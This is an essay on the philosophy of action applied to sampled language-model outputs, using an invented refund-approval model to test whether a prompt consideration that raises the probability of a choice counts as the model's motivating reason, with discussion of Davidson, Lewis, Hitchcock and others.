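# Probabilistic dependence and motivating reasons in sampled model outputs

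## How a model's choice is sampled and what a motivating reason is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and in ordinary use a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. People who work with these systems still explain the answers much as they would explain a colleague's decisions, saying, for example, that the model approved a claim because the customer had a receipt. Philosophers call the consideration in light of which an agent acted a motivating reason. Here, a consideration is any information before the model that could count for or against a choice. Most considerations in a prompt make an answer more or less likely without settling it, and it is not obvious when such a change in probability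 justifies saying that the model gave an answer because of a consideration.

### From prompt to sampled token

Models do not work on words directly. They operate on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, follow the next steps through with a customer-support agent as their example. The network processes the prompt's tokens and condenses them into a list of numbers that represents the whole context so far. It then compares this list with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a raw score, the token's logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything, so a function known as softmax turns them into probabilities:

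$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which divides every logit before the conversion to probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter.

Hydari and Iqbal give their agent four candidate next steps. Looking up the order has a logit of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 87%. Doubling it to 2 lowers that probability to 45% and raises the probability of denial from 2% to 8%. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not the order of the options.

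Many systems also drop the less probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, so it keeps more tokens when the probabilities are more spread out.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one. The line is divided into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability, and the dart is equally likely to land at any point. The token whose piece it hits is the next token. The network has already set the lengths, and the dart adds no information about language. The program then appends the token to the context, and the network scores the vocabulary again. These steps repeat until the reply ends.

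Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, without a random draw. Software usually offers it as "temperature zero", although the sampling formula divides by temperature and is therefore undefined at zero. Even this setting does not guarantee identical replies from a commercial service. Hydari and Iqbal point out that servers process many users' requests together, and that the mix of requests can alter the arithmetic slightly, which is enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first.

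### A choice as a class of outputs

"Your refund is on its way" and "We have approved your refund" are different strings of tokens and the same decision. Almost no individual string matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ possible replies of twenty tokens, and even the likeliest is usually a rare event. If the leading token held 45% of the probability at every step, the chance of drawing the leader ten times running would be about one in 3,000. What matters is the choice, the class of outputs that amount to the same decision, and its probability is the sum of theirs. *Sample What You Say* (2026), a paper on training models to sample from the distributions they state, writes this as

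$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of the reply $y$ and $\varphi$ is a parser, a rule that sorts each reply into an outcome $x$.

Because nobody can add up $10^{94}$ terms, researchers estimate the probability of each outcome by running the model many times from the same prompt and counting how often that outcome occurs, a procedure known as resampling. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For a choice whose true probability is 80%, the standard error is about four percentage points after 100 runs and a little over one after 1,000.

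Deciding how the parser sorts replies takes human judgement. Sorting is trivial if the agent must issue a formal approve or refuse command, but harder with free text. A reply that offers store credit in place of a refund could count as an approval, a refusal or a third category. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) shows the trade-off between two methods on open-ended questions with answers such as "umbrella" or "sun hat". One method calculates the probability of each answer on a prepared list. It takes little computation, but it requires knowing the acceptable answers in advance and ignores every other reply. The other generates 100 words for each question and groups them by meaning. It needs no list, but it takes more computation and the percentages depend on how the words are grouped.

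One invented case will serve from here on. A company uses a model to decide refund requests, and one customer's request mentions a bereavement. To keep the arithmetic clean, let the model reply with a single token, *approve* or *refuse*, with negligible probability on anything else, at a temperature of 1 and with no trimming. For two options softmax reduces to

$$p(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-d/T)}$$

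where $d$ is the logit of *approve* minus the logit of *refuse*. At a temperature of 1, $d$ is also the log-odds of approval, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of refusal.

| Request | Logit gap in favour of approval | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bereavement | 0.4 | about 60% | about 40% |
| With the bereavement | 1.4 | about 80% | about 20% |

The mention raises the probability of approval from roughly 60% to 80%. A thousand requests with the mention would lead to about 200 more refunds than a thousand without it.

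### Justifying, explanatory and motivating reasons

Whether the bereavement was the model's *reason* for any of those refunds depends on the kind of reason meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three uses of the word, which can be illustrated with an everyday case adapted from it. A woman vacuums her house at seven in the morning because she thinks she will have no time later. In fact, her evening appointment has been cancelled and she will have hours free.

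A justifying reason (philosophers usually say "normative") is a fact that counts in favour of an act. She has no such reason to hurry, because what she took to be a reason is false. Her motivating reason is still that there will be no time later, since she acted on that consideration. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains what she did, which here is the fact that she *believes* there will be no time. The encyclopedia makes the same distinction with Othello, whose motivating reason for killing Desdemona is an infidelity that never took place.

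The same distinctions apply to the refund case. If company policy allows for compassion, the bereavement justifies approval whether or not it influenced the model. The mention of it might also help explain an approval without having motivated it, for example if it affected the outcome only by making the request longer, and the model tends to approve long requests.

The woman with the vacuum cleaner also knows that the noise will annoy her inconsiderate neighbour, and she rather likes the idea. She may be acting on both considerations, or she may recognise both and be moved by only one. Her beliefs and desires could be the same in either case, so something else must distinguish the two cases.

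### Davidson's causal claim

The most influential modern argument about reasons depends on that difference. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers held that reasons could not be causes. As *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts, they thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not explain the kneeling by citing a cause. On their view, giving a reason redescribes the act so that it fits a familiar pattern. For example, a driver's raised arm makes sense once we learn that he is signalling a turn.

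The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) that "the primary reason for an action is its cause." He defined a primary reason as a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind, together with a belief that this act is of that kind. A driver might know that his turn is coming and that he ought to signal, yet raise his arm to wave to a friend. His reason to signal fits the act but doesn't explain it. As Davidson wrote, a person can have a reason and perform the act, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Something more must connect the reason to the act, and Davidson proposed causation because it is a relation we already understand.

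This is a challenge more than a proof, as Davidson more or less conceded when he recommended the causal scheme "failing a satisfactory alternative". Non-causalists have since offered alternatives. Martinez (2024), in *Rethinking Agent Causation*, discusses teleological realism, on which an act's goal explains it without causing it, but prefers to treat acting on a reason as a primitive relation that has no further analysis. A primitive relation gives an experimenter nothing to look for, whereas the causal claim at least suggests that a motivating reason should have a detectable effect on what happens.

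It also doesn't require a reason to produce the same act every time. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had objected that a threat can be someone's reason for acting even if the same threat in the same circumstances might not produce the same act again. Davidson agreed that no predictive law links reasons to acts, but denied that this mattered, since we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He did think that some law must cover the case under some description, perhaps a physical one. So the fact that a model refuses a fifth of bereaved customers does not by itself show that bereavement cannot motivate it.

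The claim needs two adjustments before it can apply to a model. First, Davidson treats reasons as mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now hold that what motivates us is the consideration itself. On that view, the cause is the agent's *having* the consideration, and the nearest counterpart in a model is the mention of it in the prompt together with the computation it triggers. Second, the relation between a reason and the act it explains involves more than causation, and Davidson warned that his conditions do not fully define it. Whether a random draw can count as acting for a reason at all is a separate dispute.

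### The flip test

If reasons are causes, one way to find them is the flip test, which counts a consideration as the reason for a choice only if removing it changes the choice.

The test suits a chooser that always gives the same answer to the same input. For example, a refund program with a fixed rule might approve any order less than thirty days old and any request that reports a bereavement. It approves a bereaved customer's request to return a fifty-day-old order, but refuses the same request with the bereavement deleted. This one comparison is enough to identify the bereavement as the reason, because each input has exactly one output and only the bereavement differs. For a ten-day-old order, deleting the bereavement changes nothing, so the test does not count it as the reason. The test has a well-known weakness when two considerations would each have been enough alone. If either lack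 of time or spite would have led the woman to vacuum early, she still vacuums early when one of them is removed, so the test gives the definite but possibly wrong result that neither was her reason.

The test gives no verdict on a sampled model. Removing the mention of the bereavement lowers the probability of approval from 80% to 60%, so the model has no single choice without it to compare with. If an investigator runs the refund request once with the mention and once without, the two answers will differ in 44% of such pairs. In 32% the model approves with the mention and refuses without it, and in 12% it does the reverse, as if the death had counted against the customer. But if the investigator runs the request twice without the mention, the answers will differ more often, 48% of the time, even though the prompt is identical.

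Greedy decoding would restore one answer per prompt, but the verdict would then depend on a sampling setting. Running each request a few hundred times would leave little doubt that mentioning the bereavement raises the approval rate. The customer's request mentioned it and the model approved, though it would probably have approved without the mention and could have refused in spite of it. The higher rate therefore leaves open whether the bereavement motivated the one reply she received.

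## The view that a reason moves a model by raising the chance of its choice

According to the probability-raising view, the higher approval rate is enough to show that the bereavement motivated the approval this customer received. On this view, R was the reason for a choice A if R was in the prompt, the model chose A, and A was more probable with R than it would have been without it, and there is nothing further to find out about the individual run. The view is easy to test because anyone who can resample a model can estimate both probabilities. Its support comes partly from a theory of causes and partly from an argument about what it means for one reason to be stronger than another.

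### Causes that raise probabilities

Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never develop it and some non-smokers do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains, the evidence for the causal claim is that smokers develop the disease at much higher rates. Probabilistic theories generalise from such cases. With $C$ for the candidate cause and $E$ for the effect, their starting point is

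$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \text{not-}C)$$

The British statistician I. J. Good turned the idea into a measure in the early 1960s. He defined the tendency of $C$ to cause $E$ as

$$Q(E:C) = \log \frac{P(\text{not-}E \mid \text{not-}C,\, U)}{P(\text{not-}E \mid C,\, U)}$$

where $U$ stands for the laws of nature and the circumstances just before $C$. The measure is positive whenever $C$ makes it less likely that $E$ fails to happen. In the refund case the mention halves the chance of a refusal, from 40% to 20%, which gives log 2, or about 0.69. The American philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed in 1970 that an earlier event $C$ is a "prima facie" cause of $E$ if $P(E \mid C) > P(E)$. This is equivalent to the first inequality as long as $C$ was neither certain nor impossible.

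The first inequality wrongly counts a falling barometer needle as a cause of storms. Suppose that air pressure drops on one day in ten, that a storm follows 60% of the drops and arrives on 2% of other days, and that the needle falls on exactly the days when the pressure drops. The probability of a storm is then 60% if the needle falls and 2% if it does not, so the needle meets the condition for causing storms. The inequality is also symmetric. If the needle raises the probability of a storm, then a storm raises the probability that the needle fell, and each would be a cause of the other. Glynn (2011), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, calls the unamended version "hopeless".

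Hans Reichenbach, a German-born philosopher of science, supplied the standard diagnosis. A third factor $D$ "screens off" $C$ from $E$ when

$$P(E \mid C \,\&\, D) = P(E \mid D)$$

Once we know that the pressure dropped, we learn nothing more about the storm from the barometer needle. A theory can therefore require that no earlier or simultaneous factor screens a cause off from its effect. Suppes likewise counted a prima facie cause as spurious if an earlier event accounted for the correlation.

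That removes false causes, but a third factor can also hide a real one. Suppose that in this version of the case, 80% of bereaved customers in a company's logs are returning orders late, compared with 20% of the others. For orders within the return period, the model approves 90% of requests that mention a bereavement and 80% of the others. For late orders, it approves 40% and 20%. The mention raises the chance of approval in both groups, but the approval rate across the whole log is 50% with the mention and 68% without it, so the mention appears to lower the chance.

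The usual remedy is to compare like with like by holding the background $B$ fixed:

$$P(E \mid C, B) > P(E \mid \text{not-}C, B)$$

Glynn points out that the definition then depends on what goes into $B$. If $B$ consists of the other causes of $E$, the definition of a cause is circular. If $B$ is the whole history up to $C$, the definition is not circular, but it assumes that causes never come later than their effects.

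### Lewis on chancy causes

The American philosopher David Lewis avoided conditional probabilities altogether. In his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) he asked what the effect's chance would have been if the cause had not occurred. Let $c$ and $e$ be two events that both happened, and let $x$ be the chance of $e$ immediately after $c$. Then $e$ depends causally on $c$ if

$$\text{had } c \text{ not occurred, the chance of } e \text{ would have been some } y, \text{ with } y \ll x$$

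In Lewis's example, a prankster connects a bomb to a randomizer driven by radioactive decay. The lower the setting, the less likely an explosion. But if the bomb does go off, the prankster caused the explosion, because it would have been far less probable still without the connection. Lewis found support in ordinary speech, since we say that a low setting makes it *less likely* that the prankster will cause an explosion. If improbable events could not have causes, a low enough setting would make it impossible for the prankster to cause one.

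Lewis had two reasons for preferring this formula to an inequality between conditional probabilities. First, a conditional probability is a quotient, so it is undefined when the condition has probability zero. If $c$ was bound to happen, the probability of $e$ given not-$c$ is undefined. Second, he wanted one analysis that would work whether or not the world is deterministic, since people on both sides of that question make the same everyday causal claims. The first reason matters for deployed models. If a company puts the line "be generous with grieving customers" in every prompt, its logs contain no replies produced without that line, but we can still ask how often the model would have approved without it.

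Several details of Lewis's account apply to a sampled model. He assigned chances at particular times, and the relevant time here is after the network has processed the prompt and before the program draws a token. He meant these chances to apply to a single case, so they do not depend on how often grieving customers write in. He also denied that anything could explain why a chance event happened *rather than not*. On his account, the bereavement can be a cause of the approval, but it cannot explain why the draw produced an approval rather than a refusal.

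Lewis's account fits the refund case less well in one respect, because he required the chance without the cause to be lower by a large factor, and 60% is not obviously that much lower than 80%. Anyone who applies his account to this case has to relax that requirement and decide how far.

### Setting the prompt

Luke Fenton-Glynn, who published the 2011 analysis under the name Glynn, later stated the relation in terms of interventions. An intervention sets one thing from outside and leaves its surroundings alone, and the notation for it is *do*. Fenton-Glynn, in *Probabilistic Actual Causation*, writes that $X$ taking the value $x$, rather than $x'$, raises the probability of $y$ when

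$$P(Y=y \mid do(X=x)) > P(Y=y \mid do(X=x'))$$

Someone who pushes the barometer's needle down by hand does not change the weather. Storms will then follow on 7.8% of days, which is their overall frequency, and they will follow just as often if the person holds the needle up. For a model's choice the formula becomes

$$P(A \mid do(R)) > P(A \mid do(\text{not-}R))$$

In a company's logs these quantities can differ a good deal from the conditional probabilities $P(A \mid R)$ and $P(A \mid \text{not-}R)$, because whatever leads a customer to mention a death may also go with a late return. The difference disappears when an experimenter sets the prompt. She takes one request, decides whether it will contain the mention, and leaves the rest alone. Nothing that affects the reply now also affects whether the mention is there, so the approval rate among runs with the mention is the rate that results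 from putting it there. If $W$ is the rest of the prompt,

$$P(A \mid R, W) = P(A \mid do(R), W)$$

A drug trial has to approximate this condition by randomly assigning many patients. With a language model, the experimenter can meet it almost exactly, because the prompt and the settings are the whole input. The network computes the same probabilities for a given prompt no matter who typed it, apart from small arithmetical variations between servers.

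The barometer problem also arises when the consideration appears in text that the model wrote. Suppose the model reasons in writing before it answers, and approves more often when its reasoning mentions the bereavement. An earlier step in the reasoning, perhaps a decision to be lenient, may have caused both the mention and the approval. To find out whether the mention made a difference, the experimenter has to insert or delete it and sample the rest of the reply again.

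### The strength of reasons

Pressure drops and bombs raise probabilities too, so nothing in the theory of causation explains why *reasons* in particular should work this way. Markus Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, offers an explanation in the course of an argument about free will. He addresses libertarians, who hold that people have free will and that it requires choices that earlier events do not determine. (His starting point is the rollback argument, a thought experiment in which the same choice plays out again and again from the same past.)

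Schlosser's example is Alice, who is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie. He argues that free choice presupposes a capacity for rational action, and that a rational agent's stronger reasons must at least tend to influence her more than her weaker ones. Alice may still judge that she ought to lie and then tell the truth because of her character and upbringing. Even then, both her judgement and her inclination had some influence on her before she chose. By hypothesis, neither determined the choice, but each could make one option more likely, by an amount that depended on its strength. Schlosser concludes that reasons must be able to raise and lower the objective probabilities of choices, which are features of the world and not measures of somebody's uncertainty. These probabilities need not have exact values. It's enough that Alice's reasons make her considerably more likely to tell the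 truth than to lie.

He admits that this is not a strict proof. He "simply cannot think of any other way" for reasons to influence an undetermined choice by degrees, and he leaves it to his opponents to find one. The challenge seems fair, and it is even easier to press for a model, because softmax assigns every token an exact probability and so the degrees of influence can be measured. If a model responds to the strength of reasons, a parent's death should add more to the log-odds of a refund than a cancelled holiday does. A model that gave both the same weight would be responding to hard-luck stories in general.

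But the argument shows, at most, that a reason cannot influence an undetermined choice without changing its probability. The probability-raising view also requires the converse, that whatever raised the probability was a reason for which the agent acted. Schlosser describes raising the probability and causing the choice as separate steps. He imagines that Alice's reasons first raise the probability of lying to 0.7 "and then cause her choice to lie". The second step would be redundant if raising the probability were enough.

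The American philosopher Timothy O'Connor comes closer to the full view, even though he denies that reasons are causes. O'Connor believes that a person, and not any event inside her, directly causes her free decisions. He holds that this power is by nature directed at goals, since it is the power to form an intention in order to achieve something. Buckareff examines and rejects this account in *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?* Yet O'Connor writes, in a passage from 2000 that Schlosser quotes, that recognising a reason "induces or elevates an objective propensity of the agent to initiate the behavior".

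Martinez describes O'Connor's definition, which builds on this idea. An agent *acts on* a reason R when R increases the objective probability that she does A, and she does A. Applied to a model, this definition is the view under discussion. It suggests that people who disagree about whether reasons are causes can still agree that reasons change probabilities. But it only partly supports the claim about models, because O'Connor's agent must also bring about the decision herself, and it is not obvious that a program that picks a token at random does this.

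### Every approving run

If the model answered the customer's request a thousand times, it would approve about 800 times. On the probability-raising view, the bereavement would be a reason for every approval, including any the model would have given without it. Because the bereavement makes refusal less likely, it would not be a reason for any of the roughly 200 refusals, which the model would make in spite of it.

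Counting the mention of bereavement as a reason in all 800 approvals seems too generous, since we would expect the model to approve about 600 times without it. Defenders of the view accept the result because nothing before the draw distinguishes one approval from another. In every run the network processed the same tokens, and the mention added the same 1.0 to the logit gap between approving and refusing. The runs differ only in the random number that the program drew, which has nothing to do with bereavement. If the mention were a reason in only 200 of the approvals, whether the model had that reason would depend on the random number.

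Lewis faced the same complaint about causes in general. Suppose an event had an 88% chance of happening with the cause and would have had a 3% chance without it. His imagined opponent says there is a 3% probability that the event would have happened anyway, so the cause was only probably responsible, with a probability of 97%. Lewis answered that this presupposes a hidden fact about what would have happened without the cause. The laws of nature and the earlier history do not settle that fact, because together they fix only a chance. Later events do not settle it either, because we do not carry them over when we imagine things having gone differently. He thought it better to give up the intuition than to posit such a fact.

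Lewis conceded that the complaint is "well taken" when a chance is "counterfeit", meaning that details too small to discover have already settled the outcome. Ordinary software draws pseudorandom numbers, which a formula computes from a starting value, so the draws behind a model's replies look very much like counterfeit chance. A defender of the view therefore can't simply borrow Lewis's answer. But the point about the identical processing of the mention still holds, because it concerns what the network did before any of these numbers was used.

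The view also lets a single choice have several reasons. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, describes a car crash with an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each is a cause because without it the crash would not have happened or would have been far less probable. In the same way, a receipt and a bereavement can both be reasons for an approval.

The probability-raising view handles a case that the flip test gets wrong, where either of two considerations would have been enough alone. Suppose each adds 3 to the log-odds of approval, starting from even odds. The probability of approval is then about 99.8% with both and about 95.3% with either one alone. A model that always picks the most probable token approves in all these cases, so by the flip test neither consideration was the reason. On the probability-raising view both were reasons, because removing either one lowers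 the probability of approval.

Martinez thinks O'Connor's definition counts too many reasons as ones a person acted on. In his example, Juan is on a date when he passes someone collecting for UNICEF. An altruistic reason raises the probability that he donates from 0 to 0.8. The thought of impressing his date raises it further, to 0.8001, but he completely disavows that thought. If Juan donates, O'Connor's definition implies that he acted on both reasons. Martinez argues that we should at least allow for the possibility that the thought of impressing his date played no part.

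Setting a minimum size for the shift would rule out the extra 0.0001, but the difficulty would remain if vanity contributed more. If the thought of annoying her neighbour made the woman with the vacuum cleaner at all more likely to start, then on this view she cannot have acted only because she was short of time. A defender can reply that people are often wrong about their own motives, and that a thought which made her more likely to vacuum did move her, whatever she says. That seems right for large shifts, but it is much less convincing as a rule for every case, particularly since raising a probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for causing something. Fenton-Glynn points out that this is shown by cases in which one potential cause prevents another from taking effect.

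### What a typo lacks

Raising the probability of a choice is not enough to make something a motivating reason, because any change to the tokens in a prompt can change the logits. Suppose that misspelling "received" in a refund request raises the probability of approval from 60% to 61%. The misspelling then satisfies the inequality, so if the model approves, the view implies that the misspelling was its reason. At best, the inequality identifies causes, and a motivating reason has to be a particular kind of cause.

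The same problem arises with people. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, cites psychological research showing that unconscious and subliminal factors influence what people choose. These factors help explain the choices, but they aren't the reasons for which people act. He argues that something is an agent's own reason only if the agent *takes* it as a reason, which need not involve deliberation. A man who picks up his umbrella out of habit because the sky is dark acts for a reason, even if he never deliberates. Likewise, a model that answers with a single token could be acting for a reason, even without a chain of thought.

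To take something as a reason for an act is to treat it as favouring the act. Kauppinen's *Favoring* quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that attempts to explain what it is to be a reason for something always come back to "a consideration that counts in favor of it". So the probability-raising view needs an extra condition, that the model treats R as counting in favour of A and that R raises the probability of A because of this. The second part matters because, even if the model treats the bereavement as grounds for a refund, mentioning it might raise the probability of a refund only by making the request longer, if the model tends to approve longer requests.

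It is less clear what it means for a model to treat something as favouring a choice, but an experimenter can look for signs of it. If the model treats the bereavement as grounds for a refund, the effect should depend on the meaning of the mention, not its wording. "My father died" and "I lost my dad" should have similar effects. If a later line reveals that the death occurs in the novel the customer is returning, the effect should disappear. The effect of a misspelling would not follow this pattern unless the model took the misspelling as a sign that the customer was upset, in which case it might well be a reason. Prejudice is harder to classify. A model might approve more refunds for customers whose names suggest wealth, and the effect could persist however the request was reworded. It is unclear whether the name would then be a bad reason the model acted on or something closer to a subliminal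 influence.

O'Connor's own solution appeals to the resulting decision. As Martinez reports it, an agent acts *for* a reason, and not merely *on* it, if she is conscious of the reason, forms an intention to act for the sake of a goal that the reason promotes, and has no other reason that promotes that goal. The match between the reason and the content of the intention is meant to link the two. Martinez rejects this with an example from the philosopher Randolph Clarke. If lightning starts a brush fire, no feature of the fire can explain why the lightning started it, because the fire comes afterwards. Likewise, the content of an intention cannot explain why the agent formed that intention.

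The objection applies to a model that replies, "In view of your loss, we have approved your refund." The mention of the bereavement might be evidence of what influenced the choice, but it is part of the result, so it can't be what made the bereavement a reason.

### The choice of a baseline

The inequality compares R with not-R, but R can be absent in many ways. Philosophers faced the same problem in a debate about justifying reasons. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder argued that a person has a reason to do something if some fact helps to explain why doing it would promote something she desires. On his account, an act promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than doing nothing would. Stephen Finlay has defended a related view that compares doing the act with not doing it. In these theories an act raises the probability of an outcome, whereas in the view discussed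 here a consideration raises the probability of an act. Both kinds of theory need a baseline, and critics have given cases in which the chosen baseline gives the wrong result. Suppose either of two buttons would get a woman what she wants, and she would press the second if she didn't press the first. Pressing the first then makes her no more likely to get what she wants than not pressing it would, but she still has an excellent reason to press it.

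Glynn discusses a medical example in which whether a dose raises the chance of recovery depends on what it is compared with. A doctor is equally likely to give a patient a high dose of a drug, a low dose or none, and the chances of recovery are 90%, 40% and 10% respectively. She gives the low dose and the patient recovers. The low dose raised the chance of recovery from 10% to 40% compared with no dose. But if she had not given the low dose, the chance averaged over the other two options would have been 50%, so by that comparison the low dose lowered it.

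The refund prompt allows the same move. Deleting the mention of the bereavement gives an approval rate of 60%. Replacing it with an equally long sentence about moving house might give 65%, and replacing it with the customer's own serious illness might give 85%. The bereavement raises the probability of approval compared with the first two prompts and lowers it compared with the third. Fenton-Glynn's formula handles this by including the alternative, so that $x$ *rather than* $x'$ raises the probability. Lewis required that the chance be much lower in whatever situation would have obtained without the cause, which leaves the problem of deciding what that situation is.

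The house move is probably the best comparison for identifying motivating reasons. It keeps the request about the same length and removes only the part that could count in favour of a refund, whereas the illness adds a new reason. On these invented figures, the bereavement itself adds 15 points, and having another sentence in the request adds the other five.

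## The view that a reason must be at work in the particular run

The probability-raising view treats all the approvals that follow a given prompt alike, whatever baseline we choose. Some philosophers of causation object that what brought an event about depends on what happened on that particular occasion, and that chances fixed in advance are not enough to determine it. For a model, this means that the bereavement moved it to approve this customer's refund only if the bereavement played a part in producing this reply. These philosophers point to cases in which something raises the chance of an outcome but contributes nothing to it, and to cases in which something lowers the chance of an outcome but still brings it about.

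### Idle raisers

Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, imagines two gunmen who fire independently at a Ming vase, each with a 50% chance of hitting it. The second man's shot raises the chance that the vase will shatter from 50% to 75%, but his bullet misses and the first man's breaks the vase. Beebee (2004), in *Chance-Changing Causal Processes*, gives a similar case. Fred poisons Jack's soup and Ted poisons his coffee. Jack eats the soup, feels unwell, leaves the coffee and dies. Ted's poisoning raised the chance of Jack's death but did not cause it.

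A model can show the same pattern if it writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before its answer. Suppose that the refund model now reasons in writing, and that it approves 60% of requests without the bereavement. With the bereavement in the prompt, 30% of runs reason from it and always approve. The other 70% look only at the receipt and the date, and approve 60% of the time. The overall chance of approval is then

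$$0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.72$$

Out of 1,000 runs, 720 end in approval. The model reasoned from the bereavement in 300 of these and did not use it in the other 420. The bereavement raised the chance of approval from 0.60 to 0.72, so on the probability-raising view it was a reason for all 720 approvals. But in the 420 it seems to have played no more part than the second gunman's bullet. Davidson's driver likewise had a reason to signal, but raised his arm to wave to a friend.

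Defenders of the probability-raising view argued that nothing before the draw distinguishes one approval from another. This is true of a model that replies with a single token, but a model that reasons in writing makes hundreds of draws before its answer, and by then the written reasoning visibly differs between runs.

The defenders could respond by measuring the chance later. Hitchcock reports a suggestion from the philosopher Ned Hall that a cause must raise the chance of its effect shortly before the effect happens. By the time the second bullet is clearly off course, the vase is no more likely to shatter than if the man had never fired. Hitchcock objects that we judge the case without knowing how the chances changed while the bullets were in flight. With a model, we can measure those changes by resampling from any point in the reasoning. If the model has considered only the receipt and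 the date so far, its chance of approving is 60% with or without the bereavement, so Hall's suggestion gives the right answer. It is harder to say how late to measure. Just before the final token, the text may already read "so this customer should get the refund". Approval is then almost certain whatever the prompt contains, so the bereavement barely raises the chance even in a run that reasoned from it throughout.

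Another response is to describe the outcome more precisely. In an example of Hitchcock's, Barney smokes and spends a lot of time in the sun, and he develops skin cancer. Smoking raised his chance of getting some cancer, but not of getting skin cancer, so it did not cause the cancer he got. We could likewise split approvals by their grounds. Mentioning the bereavement raises the probability of an approval that cites it from 0 to 30%, and lowers the probability of an approval based only on the receipt and the date from 60% to 42%. This gives the right answer, but only by including the grounds for the approval in the description of the outcome. The customer wants to know why she got a refund, and the refund is the same either way. There is also no natural point at which to stop adding detail, since a misspelling in the prompt could raise the probability of the exact words she received.

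### Reasons that lower the chance

Now suppose that a different customer writes that a kettle arrived damaged. Without that remark, the model applies the ordinary returns rules and approves 90% of the time. With it, 40% of runs turn to the company's policy on damaged goods instead. That policy asks for evidence, and these runs approve only half the time. The other 60% of runs apply the ordinary rules and approve 90% of the time, as before. The chance of approval is

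$$0.40 \times 0.50 + 0.60 \times 0.90 = 0.74$$

The customer's remark that the kettle arrived damaged lowers the chance of a refund by 16 points. Yet the model approved the refund in 740 of 1,000 runs, and in 200 of those it did so because of the damage. The probability-raising view implies that the damage was not a reason for any of the 740 approvals.

Philosophers have argued over cases like this for decades. *Do causes raise the chances of effects?* (Beebee 1998) discusses the best-known one, in which a squirrel kicks a golf ball away from the hole, and the ball bounces off a tree and drops in. Some philosophers say the kick caused the hole-in-one, others say the ball went in despite the kick, and some say both. Beebee concludes that common sense is not definite enough to settle the question.

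The damaged kettle seems a clearer case than the squirrel because the question is about reasons, and the model treats the damage as grounds for the refund. A squirrel's kick doesn't count in favour of anything. Beebee's example of a climber is closer to the kettle case. The climber picks the worst of several routes down a mountain and gets down safely. Her choice lowers her chance of reaching the bottom, but it is odd to deny that the route is her means of getting there.

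Hitchcock's own answer to causes that lower the chance of their effects is again to state what the cause is being compared with. A golfer's badly sliced shot caused a hole-in-one compared with not swinging at all, but not compared with hitting the ball squarely. This helps explain why people disagree about such cases, but it does not separate the 200 approvals that rest on the damage from the 540 that do not, because changing the alternative changes the verdict for all of them.

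### Processes that connect causes to effects

The obvious difference between the gunmen is that only one bullet reached the vase. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, built a theory of causation on physical connections like the one between that bullet and the vase. *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Chance Raising* (Dowe 1999) sets out a late version of it. A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that carries a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, at every moment. A causal interaction happens when two such paths cross and the objects exchange some of that quantity. The bullet carries momentum from the gun and transfers some of it to the vase on impact. No such process links the second gunman to the broken pieces.

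A connecting process is not enough to make one thing a cause of another, however. In Dowe's example, a gardener sprays a healthy plant with a weedkiller that kills nine plants in ten, and the plant survives. An unbroken series of processes runs from the spraying to the plant's later health, but the spraying did not cause the plant to survive. The difficulty is greater for a language model. The network can draw on every earlier token when it computes the next one, so some connection links every word of a request to the reply, including the misspelled ones. Hitchcock points out that light and sound also travel from the second gunman to the vase. To explain why they are the wrong sort of connection, we would probably have to talk about probabilities again. Some causes also have no connecting process. A bodyguard who steps in front of a bullet saves someone's life, but no relevant process runs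 from her to that person.

Several philosophers have therefore tried to combine processes with chances. Lewis had taken a step in this direction in *Postscripts to "Causation"*. In his example, someone throws a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, which happens to work. Throwing the switch makes the result less likely, but it raises the chance of an intermediate event inside the unreliable system. By then the reliable system is off, so the result depends on that event. Lewis concluded that the person caused the result, because each link in the chain raised the chance of the next. The damaged kettle case has the same structure. The remark raises from 0 to 40% the chance that the model uses the damage policy, and once the model uses it instead of the ordinary rules, the approval depends on that policy.

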